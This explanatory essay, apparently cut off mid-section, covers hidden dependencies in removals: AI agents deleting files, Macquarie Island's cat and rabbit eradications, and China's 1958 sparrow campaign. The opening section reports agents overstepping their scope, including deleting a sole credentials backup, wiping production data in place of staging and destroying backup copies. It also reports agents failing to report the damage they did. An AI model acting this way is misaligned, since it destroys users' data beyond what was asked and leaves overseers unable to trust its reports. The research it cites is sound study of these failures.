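# Hidden dependencies and side effects when AI systems remove or clean things up

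## Removal goals, hidden dependencies and reversibility

AI systems that can run commands and edit files now delete old files, shut down servers that look idle and remove code that nothing seems to use. Removing something can break something else that relied on it, and the instruction to remove it may not mention that dependency. Ecologists face the same problem when they eradicate an animal or a plant, as do officials when they cancel contracts or repeal rules.

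Suppose that in August a company asks an AI system to free space on a server. The system lists the largest folders, finds a 60-gigabyte one that nothing has opened for seven months, and deletes it. Disk usage drops, and the system reports that the task is done. In January, a program that compiles the company's tax figures once a year can't find the folder and writes a report full of zeros. A second program copies the zeros into a tax filing.

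The AI system in this story is an *agent*, meaning that it acts through tools, for example by running commands or editing files, as well as producing text. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) use the word in much the same way in *Revisable by Design*, for systems whose steps have observable effects outside the conversation. The distinction matters because, as Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, a filter that can catch a harmful sentence cannot undo a deletion.

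To free space, the agent took on a *removal goal*, an instruction or subtask that succeeds when something is no longer there. The folder was the *target*, the thing to remove. In other cases the target may be a species, a server, a piece of code, a contract or a rule. The tax program had a *dependency* on the folder, a relation in which one thing works or survives only because another is present. This was a *hidden dependency* because the agent's information did not show it when the agent made its decision, even though an accountant in the same office might have known about it. The report full of zeros is a *side effect*, a change that the removal caused but that was not part of the goal. Together with the false filing, it forms a *cascade*, a chain of side effects in which each change causes the next.

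### Why removal differs from addition

When an agent adds a feature to a website, the person who asked for it will try it and will often notice a fault right away. After a removal there is nothing to try, so the obvious check is whether the target is gone. That check passes even if something else depended on the target.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put five files in a folder: two pieces of rubbish, two project documents, and a file named .env.old that held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. They asked four agent products, in casual language, to tidy up. Three of the four deleted the password file. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Code deleted all five files, and the automatic scoring rule still recorded a success because the rubbish was gone.

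Removing something can cause harm where the remover isn't looking, and the harm may appear late. Google's *Data Integrity*, a guidance chapter for engineers who run large services, describes a review of 19 data recoveries at the company. The hardest involved gradual data corruption or deletion that was discovered weeks to months after the faulty software was released.

Whoever investigates the zeros in January cannot open the deleted folder to see what it held, and the deletion itself may have left little trace. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested six small language models on database tasks that contained hazards. When an agent did damage, at least one time in five it did not adequately report what it had done, usually because it had used up its permitted steps before writing a report.

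Additions can also do damage, sometimes just as late, but they are easier to undo. Zhai and colleagues list creating a file and deleting it as actions that cancel each other out. However, an agent needs only the file's name to undo a creation, while undoing a deletion requires the file's contents, which are lost unless someone kept a copy.

### Environments, backups and version control

Companies usually run the same software in several places at once. The *production environment* is the live system that users rely on, and it contains real customer and order data. A *test environment* is a separate copy in which programmers can break things without harming anyone. *Staging* is a test copy that closely resembles production, so that the final test of a change before it goes live is realistic. Because of this resemblance, an agent may be able to identify which copy it is working on only by a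 name or an address.

A *backup* is a copy of data that someone can load back after a loss. Other copies can look like backups but fail when people need them. Many systems keep live duplicates of their data on several machines, but Google warns that an erroneous deletion spreads to all of them, probably before anyone notices. An archive for auditors may take a week to search, and the running program cannot load it. Even a real backup may turn out to be empty or incomplete if nobody has practised restoring it. When Gmail lost a significant amount of user data in February 2011, Google's engineers recovered more than 99% of it from tape within the time they had estimated, which they credited to planning and earlier rehearsals.

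*Version control* programs such as Git store each version of a project's files that a programmer chooses to save, along with who made the change. Deleting a file removes it from the current version but not from earlier ones, so it can be recovered if someone saved it there. Programmers commonly keep passwords out of version control for security, and bulky data out because of its size, so neither .env.old nor the 60-gigabyte folder would normally be in it.

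### Three ways a removal goes wrong

An agent can remove the wrong thing because it mistakes one object for another. In the database experiments of Kaya and colleagues, 57 trials on a database program called Valkey ended in permanent loss, and in 23 of them a command meant to empty the staging data emptied the production data instead. The experimenters' layout contributed to this, because they had put the production data in the compartment where every connection starts, so an agent that didn't switch compartments wiped it.

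In other cases the agent correctly identifies what to remove but also removes things it shouldn't. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of harmful behaviour in coding agents, gives the example of /tmp, a folder where programs leave temporary files. A user may well have asked the agent to delete temporary files that a task generated, but deleting unrelated files from the same folder goes beyond that request. How often agents exceed their scope depends a good deal on how clearly it is stated. When Qu and colleagues removed an explicit statement of scope from their prompts, the share of Claude Code runs with out-of-scope actions of any kind, including deletions, rose from 0% to 17.1%. The rate also depends on the product around the model. Across different underlying models, it ranged from 5.4% to 27.7% for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and from 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which asks before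 it continues.

An agent can also remove exactly the right thing and break something that relied on it. In the tax program example, the agent identified the folder correctly but did not know that something else relied on it, so greater care in identifying the folder would not have helped. Google's chapter on deprecation, the planned retirement of old software, cites Hyrum's Law, a rule of thumb that the more users a system has, the more likely it is that some of them use it in ways nobody foresaw. Asking everyone beforehand would not find every dependency, because some teams at Google do not know that they depend on an obsolete system.

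Finally, a removal can also destroy the means of recovery. Kaya and colleagues placed a full copy of a shop's order records beside the original, in the same database. In one task, the agent was asked to tidy production by removing everything outside a list of five data sets, which did not include the copy. In another, it was told that the disk was 95% full and asked to free up space. With nine database programs in their default settings, 392 trials across all tasks ended in permanent loss. In 215 of these, the agent destroyed only the backup copy and left the live orders intact. An agent that followed the list had arguably done as it was told, and the loss would become apparent only after some later mistake, when somebody needed the copy. The models were far weaker than the best now available, so the counts are a poor guide to how often a leading agent would do this. But a stronger model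 could also mistake a backup for clutter, since both can be large, seldom-used duplicates.

A single deletion can go wrong in two of these ways at once. For example, the file .env.old was outside the scope of the request and was also a backup.

### Chesterton's fence

A familiar way to avoid breaking hidden dependencies is to find out what a thing is for before removing it. This principle is now called Chesterton's fence, after G. K. Chesterton, who imagined a fence across a road in *The Thing* (1929). One reformer says, "I don't see the use of this; let us clear it away." A more intelligent reformer refuses and tells the first to go away and think. Once the first can explain the fence's use, the second may let him destroy it.

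Chesterton points out that the fence "did not grow there". Somebody put it up, presumably thinking it would do somebody some good, so a person who sees no point in it has probably overlooked something. He does allow removal. Someone who knows how an institution arose may conclude that its purposes were bad or have become bad, or that it no longer serves them. The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down* traces a shorter saying to a 1945 notebook of John F. Kennedy's. That saying keeps the prohibition but drops the explicit permission.

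The argument overlooks some dependencies, because the reason somebody built a thing can be quite different from the uses others now make of it, which is the point of Hyrum's Law. An engineer may have created the 60-gigabyte folder for a single data transfer, and the accountant may have found it handy afterwards. An agent that traced the original purpose would learn that the transfer finished years ago, and would delete the folder with more confidence than before. Other targets, such as wild species, were never built by anyone, so there is no original purpose to recover, yet a great deal may depend on them.

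Applied strictly, however, a ban on removing whatever one does not understand would preserve everything whose purpose people have forgotten, including much of what needs clearing away. Google treats code as a liability because someone has to maintain and run it for as long as it exists. Its engineers observe that every organisation of reasonable size has projects that people still use but nobody clearly owns. In their account, never retiring anything means committing to maintain every old system for ever. If the only person who knew why something exists has left, a remover told to go away and think may never find the reason, and so needs a way to remove things that limits the harm from a mistake.

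### Reversible, compensable, soft and staged removal

A removal is *reversible* if someone who has the means and the authority can restore the earlier state in full. If the agent had copied the folder to another disk and checked the copy before deleting the original, the owner could have restored everything. In classical planning theory, as *POLAR* (2026) summarises it, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the starting state, and later work treats reversibility as a matter of degree. The classical definition requires only that such a sequence exists, but in practice someone must also be able to carry it out.

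In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) base a scale for agents' tool calls on three requirements for exact restoration. First, a complete record of the earlier state must exist. Second, whoever acts must already be able to write that state back without another person's help; it is not enough that someone else could. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. The third requirement fails once the false tax filing has gone out, because putting the folder back does not recall the filing.

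Restoring the earlier state can also destroy newer work. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, let a second writer change it, and then tried to undo the first edit. Putting back the saved original erased the second writer's work every time. A method that compared all three versions kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits had changed the same line, the method stopped and left the file unchanged.

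A removal is *compensable* if nobody can fully restore the earlier state, but the remaining difference is bounded and the people concerned accept it. Suppose an agent deletes a document, and last night's backup restores everything except today's edits. If the owner knows what is missing and agrees to retype it, the deletion is compensable. If there is no backup or other copy, the deletion is irreversible.

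*Soft deletion* makes a target unavailable but keeps it restorable for a fixed period. A computer wastebasket that empties itself after 30 days does this for files, and Gmail does it for messages. Google gives 15 to 60 days as the usual range and sees little reason to go longer, because most of the problems it deals with surface within 60 days. GitLab's *Data deletion guidelines*, written for the programmers of a service that hosts software projects, recommend marking data for later deletion over destroying it at once. AIP, a set of design rules for the interfaces between programs, pairs soft deletion with an undelete command and a purge time, after which the data is permanently deleted. Files in the wastebasket still take up room, so an agent trying to free disk space has a reason to empty the wastebasket too, which removes the means of recovery.

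*Staged removal* means removing something in steps and observing the effects of each step before deciding whether to continue, stop or go back. An agent could block all access to a file for an hour, then for a day, then for a week, and delete it only if nothing failed. Google does this with whole systems. In the weeks and months before a shutdown, it announces planned outages of increasing length, and these outages often expose dependencies that nobody knew about.

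None of these waiting periods would have saved the tax figures. Blocking the folder for a week in August would have disrupted nothing, and a 60-day wastebasket would have been emptied in October, before the program ran in January. The wait would have to be longer than the longest gap between two uses of the folder, and an agent that does not know about the program cannot know how long that gap is.

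## Macquarie Island: removing cats where rabbits also lived

Macquarie Island is 34 kilometres long and 5 wide, and lies in the Southern Ocean about 1,500 kilometres south-east of Tasmania. In 2000, rangers from the Tasmania Parks and Wildlife Service killed the last of its feral cats. They had removed exactly what they meant to remove, but within about six years rabbits had eaten large areas of the island down to short turf or bare ground. Ecologists have argued ever since about how much of that damage the loss of the cats caused.

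### From the first cats to the rabbit boom

Sealers reached the island in 1810 and had probably brought cats by 1815 (Springer 2016, *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic*). Rats and mice came ashore by accident. In 1878 sealers released rabbits for food on the island, whose plants had evolved without grazing animals.

Cats and rabbits both did a great deal of harm. By one estimate from the early 1970s, cats killed 60,000 seabirds a year. Botanists had warned about the rabbits since the 1950s, and poisoned oats did little to reduce their numbers. Rangers then tried the Myxoma virus, which causes the rabbit disease myxomatosis. The first release, in 1966, failed, presumably because the island had no insect to carry the virus. Rangers introduced the European rabbit flea in 1968, spent ten years spreading it, and released another strain of the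 virus in 1978.

This time it worked. In *Using long-term population trends of an invasive herbivore to quantify the impact*, Terauds, Doube and colleagues (2014) estimate that the island had over 350,000 rabbits in the late 1970s and fewer than 30,000 through the 1980s and early 1990s. Earlier estimates of the peak were only around 130,000 to 150,000, partly because observers with binoculars had missed more than half of the rabbits that a thermal camera could detect.

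The vegetation recovered, but the cats had lost much of their food. Bradshaw (2004), writing in *Australasian Science*, reported that they went back to eating burrow-nesting seabirds such as prions and shearwaters. The loss of rabbits also harmed skuas, large predatory seabirds that hunted them. About four years after rabbit control began, the number of skua breeding sites had fallen by 54% on the island's central plateau, although it had risen by 17% near the coast. The cats' return to eating seabirds helped prompt the removal of the cats. Rangers had been killing cats since 1975. They began an eradication programme in 1985, expanded it in the late 1990s with federal money, and finished in 2000.

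Rabbit numbers began to rise slowly in the second half of the 1990s, then climbed steeply to about 221,000 in 2005. By 2007, satellite images showed change over nearly 40% of the island, and moderate to severe change over almost 20%, according to *While the cat's away*, innovations-report's announcement of the research that started the dispute. Rabbits also loosened the hillsides. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Macquarie Island's astounding recovery, ten years on from rats, mice and rabbits* (2024) describes a landslide that killed hundreds of king penguins.

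### Were the cats holding the rabbits down?

Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009) argued in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* that the cats had been keeping rabbits scarce, and that removing the cats had set off a cascade through the food web, from cats to rabbits to plants. They combined rabbit counts, measurements of vegetation in small plots, and satellite images of the whole island. The plots and images document what the rabbits did to the vegetation, which hardly anyone disputes. The claim about the cats rests on the rabbit counts and on a calculation from the cats' diet, which estimated that the cats could have eaten between 4,000 and 13,700 rabbits, most or all of those then thought to be on the island.

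Later that year, Dowding, Murphy and colleagues replied in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island* that the virus had been failing at the same time. One of those colleagues, Springer, worked for the agency that had removed the cats. The laboratory that made the virus supplied no new stock from early 1999 until late 2000. It produced a final batch in October 2000, with an expiry date of April 2002, and rangers rationed it over smaller and smaller areas until it ran out in 2006. Blood samples from 2004 showed that many live rabbits had been exposed to the virus and survived. Two decades of plant regrowth had also given the rabbits plenty to eat, and warm autumns may have helped their young survive.

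Dowding and colleagues doubted that cats had ever controlled the rabbits. Cats had been on the island for about 60 years when the rabbits arrived, yet the rabbits flourished. Before 1978, both animals were abundant. The diet calculation also did not account for rabbit breeding. At the rate a field study recorded in 1974–75, 2,000 adult females would produce almost 40,000 young in a year, far more than the cats could eat.

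It helps to set out which controls were acting when, using the later population estimates of Terauds and colleagues.

| Years | Cats | Virus | Rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1978 | Present | Not yet established | Peak above 350,000 |
| 1979–1998 | Present, with intensive hunting near the end | Regular releases | Fall below 30,000, then a slow rise |
| 1999–2006 | Last one killed in 2000 | Irregular and ageing supply | Rise to about 221,000 |
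| 2007–2010 | None | No releases | About 136,000 in 2010 |

Neither cats without the virus nor a faltering virus without cats kept rabbits scarce. The counts don't cover a period with no cats and a fully supplied virus, so nobody can read the effect of the cats directly from them. The last row complicates the comparison further, since rabbit numbers fell from their peak with neither control in place, probably because the rabbits had eaten so much of their food.

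Bergstrom and colleagues replied in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited* that when rabbits arrived, seabirds were so plentiful that the cats had little need to eat rabbits. By 1997 seabird numbers had collapsed and rabbits were the cats' only major food, so cats might have controlled rabbits in the 1990s even though they had not in the 1870s.

Bergstrom and colleagues also had new data on the virus. Rangers spread it by shooting live rabbits with air-gun pellets soaked in it, and had recorded the number of hits. Hits dropped in 2000 but in later years were mostly within or above the earlier range. The group fitted its models again for 1991 to 2006, this time assuming that hits after 2002 had almost no effect because the virus was out of date. In the models, removing the cats accounted for about 20,000 extra rabbits with one set of rabbit counts and about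 40,000 with the other. The number of hits had a statistically significant effect only with the first set, and the group called that effect small.

The virus's estimated effect looks small because it is the effect of a single hit. In the first model, the absence of cats multiplies the rabbit population by about 1.5. Going from 500 hits a year to almost none has about the same effect, and the scale on the paper's chart of annual hits runs to 1,600. The model supports the conclusion that cats affected rabbit numbers, but it is much weaker evidence that the virus mattered little. It also draws on only sixteen years, in which the cats disappeared once and the virus faded soon afterwards.

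The timing of the rabbit boom somewhat supports Bergstrom's side. The rabbits began to increase before the virus supply broke down in 1999, and *Introduced species and extreme weather as key drivers of reproductive output* (2020), a study of the island's albatrosses, dates the start of intensive cat control to 1996. But recovering vegetation could also have caused a slow rise at that time.

Dowding and colleagues raised a possibility that would fit most of the evidence. The virus may have reduced the rabbits to a density at which cats could keep their numbers down, and rabbits blinded by the disease would have been easy to catch. They knew of no evidence for or against this idea. If it is right, the virus and the cats each controlled rabbits partly because of the other, and it makes little sense to ask which one's loss caused the boom. Later accounts mostly list several causes together. The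 Threatened Species Recovery Hub (2017), an Australian research programme, named the loss of the cats, a weaker virus and regrown vegetation as the likely ones. In 2016, though, Springer still gave most weight to the virus and the food supply.

A programmer with a similar doubt could restore the deleted program and see whether the fault went away. Nobody was going to release cats on Macquarie again, and the rabbits are now gone too, so researchers can't settle the argument with new counts.

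### What the managers knew

Bergstrom and colleagues described the rabbit boom as predictable from the island's history but "not fully anticipated". Dowding and colleagues objected that the 1996 plan for the cats included a clear warning that rabbits might increase. The plan also set aside money for the virus and made rabbit control part of the campaign's tactics. Bergstrom's group agreed that the warning was there, but found that it took up a single sentence. The plan dealt mainly with the opposite danger, that controlling rabbits while leaving the cats would make the cats turn to preying on the remaining seabirds. Others writing at the time assumed that the vegetation would keep recovering.

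The managers had written down the link between cats and rabbits, so it was not a hidden dependency, but they had not estimated how large the effect might be. The hidden dependency was outside the food web. Keeping rabbit numbers low depended on a laboratory continuing to make the virus, and according to Dowding and colleagues, nobody knew when the cat eradication began that it would be unavailable after 2000. The first shortage came about a year before the last cat died, and a fresh batch followed, so the problem may have looked temporary at the time.

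Bergstrom and colleagues argued that managers who expected a large effect would have put much more effort into other rabbit controls once they learned that production of the virus would stop. That criticism holds whichever side is right about the cats, because if the virus was the main control on rabbits, losing it gave managers even more reason to act quickly.

Bergstrom's group said that their paper had not addressed whether the managers should have left the cats alone. Dowding and colleagues pointed to rapid gains for seabirds. Grey petrels bred on the island in 2000 after an absence of more than 80 years, and blue petrels and fairy prions began to return from rock stacks offshore. The often-repeated figure of 60,000 seabirds killed by cats each year comes from the 1970s. It probably overstates how many cats were still killing in the 1990s, when far fewer birds were left, but the smaller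 numbers also made each remaining colony easier to wipe out.

The managers also could not have removed the cats, rabbits and rodents all at once. When they concluded that the cats had to be removed, nobody knew how to clear rabbits and rodents from an island this large. Even in 2004, when planning for that began, the largest islands cleared of black rats and house mice were about 1,000 and 800 hectares respectively, according to Springer. Macquarie covers 12,785 hectares. The alternative was to leave the cats in place for another decade or so and wait for better methods.

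Bergstrom and colleagues warned that further conservation work would cost more than A$24 million. Most of the money was for bait, transport and delivery, which would have cost about the same with cats on the island. Managers had already planned in 1991 to eradicate or control the rabbits, rats and mice once suitable techniques existed, so the many readers who took the figure as the bill for removing the cats misread it. Going ahead with the cat removal may have led to several years of severe grazing. Dowding's group thought the vegetation would probably recover, as it had before. Bergstrom's group was less confident that no permanent damage had occurred, and noted that Tasmania had listed four of the island's plant species as endangered.

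### Removing the rabbits, rats and mice together

New Zealand's removal of Norway rats from remote Campbell Island in 2001 persuaded the Tasmanian agency that a much larger operation was possible. The rabbits, rats and mice on Macquarie would all eat the same poisoned bait, so planners decided to target them together. The Tasmanian and federal governments committed A$24.7 million in 2007. Helicopters would spread cereal pellets containing the rodent poison brodifacoum, which planners expected to kill all the rodents and more than 99% of the rabbits. Hunters with trained dogs would then look for surviving rabbits.

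Brodifacoum stays toxic in a dead animal and can kill birds that scavenge the carcass. The team therefore worked in winter, when skuas and many other predators are mostly away. Helicopters began baiting in June 2010, but low cloud and high winds grounded them for three weeks at a stretch. In July, with about 8% of the island baited, the team stopped for the year. Continuing would have put more birds at risk, with no guarantee of finishing before the wildlife returned in spring. Searchers found 960 carcasses even after this limited baiting. The federal environment department commissioned a review, which concluded that abandoning the project would harm the island more than the further bird deaths likely if it continued.

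The team returned in 2011 and added a step. In February, about two and a half months before the first bait drop, they released rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus on grated carrot at ten sites. It killed an estimated 80–90% of the rabbits without poisoning anything that ate them. The interval had to be long enough for the carcasses to disappear, but short enough that regrowing plants would not draw the surviving rabbits away from the bait. Helicopters then baited the whole island twice and selected areas a third time. Although searchers looked harder than in 2010, they found 0.11 carcasses per hectare baited (1,464 in total), down from 0.93.

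Hunters and their dogs killed the last known rabbits in November 2011. They had killed 13 since the baiting, including a litter of four. Teams kept searching for more than two years and covered over 92,000 kilometres from the start of the hunt. In April 2014, the Parks and Wildlife Service declared that all three species were gone. The project had cost about A$20 million. Its success still depends on inspectors checking every cargo, and after the baiting someone found mouse droppings in a delivery to the island.

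Tussock grasses and large-leaved herbs spread back over the slopes. By 2024, one biologist described walking through tussocks twice his height. Several petrel species bred more widely or more successfully, and early observations suggested that spiders and moths had increased. Springer notes that a lack of money hampered systematic study of these changes, so the evidence is better for some species than others.

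The best-studied harm was to the skuas. Travers, Lea and colleagues (2020), in *Bottom-up effect of eradications*, used ten years of breeding surveys and chemical traces of diet in feathers. Their results (summarised by the Threatened Species Recovery Hub in 2021) show two causes of decline: poison, which was implicated in the deaths of at least 500 skuas, and the loss of a major food source for the survivors. Nest density fell from 7.14 per square kilometre before the eradication to 3.73 in the first three years after it, and recovered only to 4.46 in the next four. Pairs raised about one chick per nest before the eradication but fewer than one for every two nests afterwards, with no recovery during the surveys. Skuas near penguin colonies did better because they could switch to eating penguins.

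Managers had expected some skuas to die and the population to settle at a lower level, but had not estimated how much lower. Springer thought rabbits had supported more skuas on the plateau than the island could otherwise feed. Lea questioned this in a 2021 statement from the University of Tasmania's marine institute, IMAS, *Research reveals flow-on effect of invasive mammal eradication on remote Macquarie Island*. Cats and rats had destroyed much of the skuas' earlier seabird prey, so rabbits had probably replaced it and kept skua numbers steady. If so, the skuas had come to depend on one invasive species because others had removed their food. Skua breeding sites on the plateau had already declined after the first rabbit virus, a warning of what would happen when rabbits became scarce.

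By 2024, a Tasmanian government biologist was saying that the affected birds were returning to their former numbers and calling their deaths "a price we were prepared to pay". That fairly describes the decision to use poison, but it fits the loss of food less well, because nobody had worked out beforehand how many birds would die from it.

### How often eradications do harm

Most island eradications do not end in a dispute like Macquarie's. Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, collected 1,550 eradication attempts on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. Of the 1,227 that were finished and had no later reinvasion, 1,081 (88%) succeeded. Success here means only that the target species was gone, so the removal of Macquarie's cats counts as a success regardless of its effect on the rabbits.

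*Invasive mammal eradication on islands results in substantial conservation gains* (2016), by Holly Jones and a team of about thirty, is the main source on how eradications affect other species. According to the conservation group Island Conservation, the paper found that eradications benefited 596 populations of 236 native species on 181 islands. They harmed eight populations of seven native species. Four threatened species moved to a lower category of extinction risk as a direct result of eradications, and none moved to a higher one.

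This is strong evidence that eradicating invasive mammals usually helps native wildlife, but weaker evidence that side effects are rare, because people often did not look for them. Jones's team called the monitoring of outcomes sporadic and limited, and suspected that many benefits had also gone unrecorded. Nearly a decade later, *Decadal change in seabird-driven isotopes on islands with differing invasion histories* (2025) describes monitoring as rare once a team has confirmed that the target is gone, and as tending to cover only a few species. Counting species also gives the same weight to a brief dip in a population as to a collapse.

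In the year after the last cat died on Macquarie, Zavaleta, Hobbs and Mooney (2001), in *Viewing Invasive Species Removal in a Whole-Ecosystem Context*, accepted that eradications often have striking benefits but argued that removing one species in isolation can cause unexpected changes. They expected this to happen more often where several invaders interact, because removing a predator may allow another invader that it was eating to multiply. They also expected it more often where an invader has been present so long that it has displaced native species and taken over their roles. Macquarie was an example of both, with four interacting invasive mammals and a native skua that fed on rabbits.

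They proposed planning for the whole ecosystem. Before removing anything, managers would work out which species eat which and what role each invader now fills, and treat eradication as one part of a longer process of assessment and restoration. Dowding's group and Bergstrom's group both endorsed careful assessment before and after a removal. Ecologists have since built a model of Macquarie's food web for this purpose, based only on whether each species tends to increase or reduce another.

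Other islands have similar dependencies between species. On Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, cats eat the rats that prey on red-tailed tropicbirds, and *Modeling total predation to avoid perverse outcomes from cat control* warns that reducing the cats could leave the birds worse off. On California's northern Channel Islands, feral pigs attracted golden eagles, which drove three subspecies of island fox close to extinction. *Does the order of invasive species removal matter* treats the order of removal as critical there, because eagles that lose the pigs may turn to the remaining foxes.

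Indirect effects can also be the reason a removal works. On Hawadax Island in Alaska, rats preyed on the shorebirds that fed along the rocky coast. *Indirect effects of invasive rat removal* found that eleven years after an eradication team removed the rats, shorebirds were again the top predators, the invertebrates they ate had declined, and seaweed had spread, as ecologists had predicted. Ecologists knew the chain of effects on Hawadax and could compare the island with rat-free islands nearby. Macquarie's managers had no such comparison, and they were relying on a virus whose supply was about to run out.

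## China's 1958 campaign against sparrows

In 1958, the Chinese government mobilised people across the country to exterminate sparrows because the birds ate grain. But sparrows also ate insects that attacked the crops. Within two years the birds had almost vanished, and China was in a famine that killed between 16.5 and 45 million people. Historians have long suspected a connection. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes about a fifth of the lost harvest and nearly two million deaths to the killing of the sparrows.

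### Why the government targeted sparrows

In 1955, while officials were drafting a long-term plan for agriculture, farmers told Mao Zedong, the Communist Party's chairman, that sparrows were eating their grain. He put the birds on a list of "four pests" to eliminate within seven years. The other three were rats, flies and mosquitoes, which spread disease, and few people objected to killing those.

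According to Down To Earth's *World Sparrow Day 2025*, Chinese scientists had calculated that each sparrow ate 4.5 kilograms of grain a year, so killing a million of them would feed 60,000 people. The calculation left out how sparrows help the harvest by eating insects. They live mainly on grain and other farm produce in winter, but in spring and summer they eat many insects, which can make up 70–80% of a fledgling's diet.

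Zhu Xi, a biologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned at the time that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to eliminate sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of insects and had to import sparrows from other countries. Zhu wanted more research before anyone decided whether the birds did more harm than good. Frank and colleagues describe widespread opposition among Chinese scientists, but some experts disagreed with them. *Tikhon Efimovich Boldyrev (1900–1984)* reports that Boldyrev, a Soviet epidemiologist working in China, strongly supported the campaign against all four pests, but as a way to stop diseases such as malaria and plague rather than to raise harvests.

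Mao could therefore have known that the harvest depended on sparrows. As with the cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island, experts had pointed out the link beforehand, but nobody had estimated how large the effect would be.

### Counting dead birds

The killing intensified in the spring of 1958 as part of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise China rapidly. Sparrows were the easiest of the four pests to attack, so local governments put them first. They mobilised millions of state employees and volunteers, who tore down nests, broke eggs, killed chicks and shot at birds with slingshots. In many places, people banged pots and pans to keep sparrows in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. Some sparrows took refuge in the grounds of the Polish embassy in Beijing, whose staff refused to let the hunters in. People surrounded the embassy and drummed for two days, and the staff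 then had to clear away the dead birds with shovels.

Officials measured progress by the number of sparrows killed. Gizmodo quotes a report of 194,432 killed by eight in the evening on a single day. Salvador (2023) cites an estimate of 800,000 for three days in Beijing. Provincial newspapers printed totals too, and the national figure eventually reached about two billion. Local officials had reasons to exaggerate, and researchers treat these numbers with considerable scepticism, according to VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026). Salvador thinks the real number is impossible to know but was probably several hundred million.

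Even an accurate count of dead sparrows would have been a poor measure of success, because the government's goal was more grain. Crop yields were falling in 1960, when Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin called the campaign's achievement "more than clear" because, he said, sparrows had mostly gone and yields were growing steadily. Accurate harvest figures would have exposed the mistake, but local officials were inflating those too.

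By then there were many reports of insect outbreaks in the countryside, and insects had stripped the leaves from trees in several large cities. In November 1959, Zhang Jinfu, the Academy's party secretary, wrote Mao a report on the costs and benefits of sparrows, with detailed data on their diet. Mao decided in March 1960 to stop the killing, and in April bedbugs officially replaced sparrows on the list. China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union to rebuild the population, or one for every 8,000 in the official death toll, although Frank and colleagues had difficulty finding formal confirmation of the imports.

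### How killing sparrows could reduce the harvest

When people kill sparrows, more crop-eating insects survive, including locusts and planthoppers. The survivors breed, so the next generation is larger and does more damage. Killing sparrows immediately saves any grain they would have eaten, but the losses to insects build up over several seasons. The first results can therefore look better than the later ones.

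Frank and colleagues illustrate this with the Lotka–Volterra model, a standard pair of equations for a predator and its prey:

change in pests = (*r* × pests) − (*α* × pests × predators)

change in predators = (*β* × pests × predators) − (*D* × predators)

Here *r* is the rate at which pests multiply, *α* is the rate at which predators eat them, *β* is the rate at which eaten pests become new predators, and *D* is the predators' death rate. Removing predators shrinks the loss term in the first equation, so the pests multiply faster than they die.

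The group ran the model 2,000 times with randomly chosen values, removing between 1% and 20% of all the predators that eat crop pests. Crop damage rose by as much as 40% in some runs. No measurements of these values exist for China around 1960, so the group borrowed ranges from other uses of the model. The simulation makes it plausible that a moderate loss of predators could cause a large loss of grain, but it cannot establish that this happened.

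### Comparing counties with more and fewer sparrows

Nobody had counted China's sparrows before the campaign, so the researchers estimated where the birds had lived. They used modern sightings from eBird, a database compiled by birdwatchers, to work out which climates, soils and elevations suit sparrows, then scored each county on how well it matched. They tested the method on 518 bird species in the United States, where trained observers do count birds, and found that places with higher scores tended to have higher counts.

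The harvest data come from county gazetteers, local histories published mostly in the 1990s, when their compilers no longer had production targets to meet. The sample covers 1954 to 1965 and contains 610 rural counties, of which 421 grew rice and 495 grew wheat.

Their method, called difference in differences, compares how much two groups changed. In a simple example using raw death rates, annual deaths in counties with below-median sparrow scores rose from 11.8 per 1,000 people in 1954–1957 to 17.9 in 1958–1961, an increase of 6.1. In counties with above-median scores, they rose from 12.3 to 21.2, an increase of 8.9. The famine struck both groups, so the increase they share is not evidence of the campaign's effect. The difference between the two increases, 2.8 deaths per 1,000, is attributed to the campaign on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

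The main estimates come from a more flexible version:

outcome = county effect + year effect + (*β* for that year × sparrow score) + error

The county effect absorbs lasting differences such as soil quality, and the year effect absorbs shocks that hit the whole country. Each year's *β* (unrelated to the *β* in the predator model) then measures how much more the outcome had changed since 1957 in counties that suited sparrows.

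### Estimated losses of grain and lives

For each standard deviation increase in the sparrow score, a county's output in 1958–1961 fell by a further 5.3% for rice and 8.7% for wheat. The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.5% to 10% for rice and 3% to 14% for wheat, so the data support a loss but leave its size uncertain. The timing fits a slow build-up of insects. The estimated effect on wheat was close to zero in 1958 and peaked in 1961. The effect on rice grew every year until 1962, two years after the killing stopped.

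The evidence on deaths is weaker. In 1960, the worst year of the famine, a one-standard-deviation increase in the score was associated with 3.3 more deaths per 1,000 people, against an average of 33.9. Over 1958–1961, the estimate based on the score was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When the researchers instead split the counties at the median score and weighted them by population, they found a statistically significant 5.1 extra deaths per 1,000 people a year in the upper half.

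Frank and colleagues attribute 19.6% of China's crop losses during the famine to the sparrow campaign, along with 1.95 million deaths, or 6.5% of all deaths in those years. Under other assumptions, the shares range from about 13% to 26% for crop losses and from 1.8% to 6.7% for deaths. The main estimate for deaths is therefore near the top of its range, and the bottom would mean roughly 550,000 deaths. These ranges reflect different methods of calculation and do not include the statistical uncertainty in each estimate.

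The crop figure also depends heavily on using 1957 as the baseline. In the study's yearly estimates, counties that suited sparrows did unusually well at growing rice in 1957 compared with 1954 and 1956. Measuring from the 1954–1957 average instead would reduce the estimated rice loss by more than a third.

### Could something else explain the pattern?

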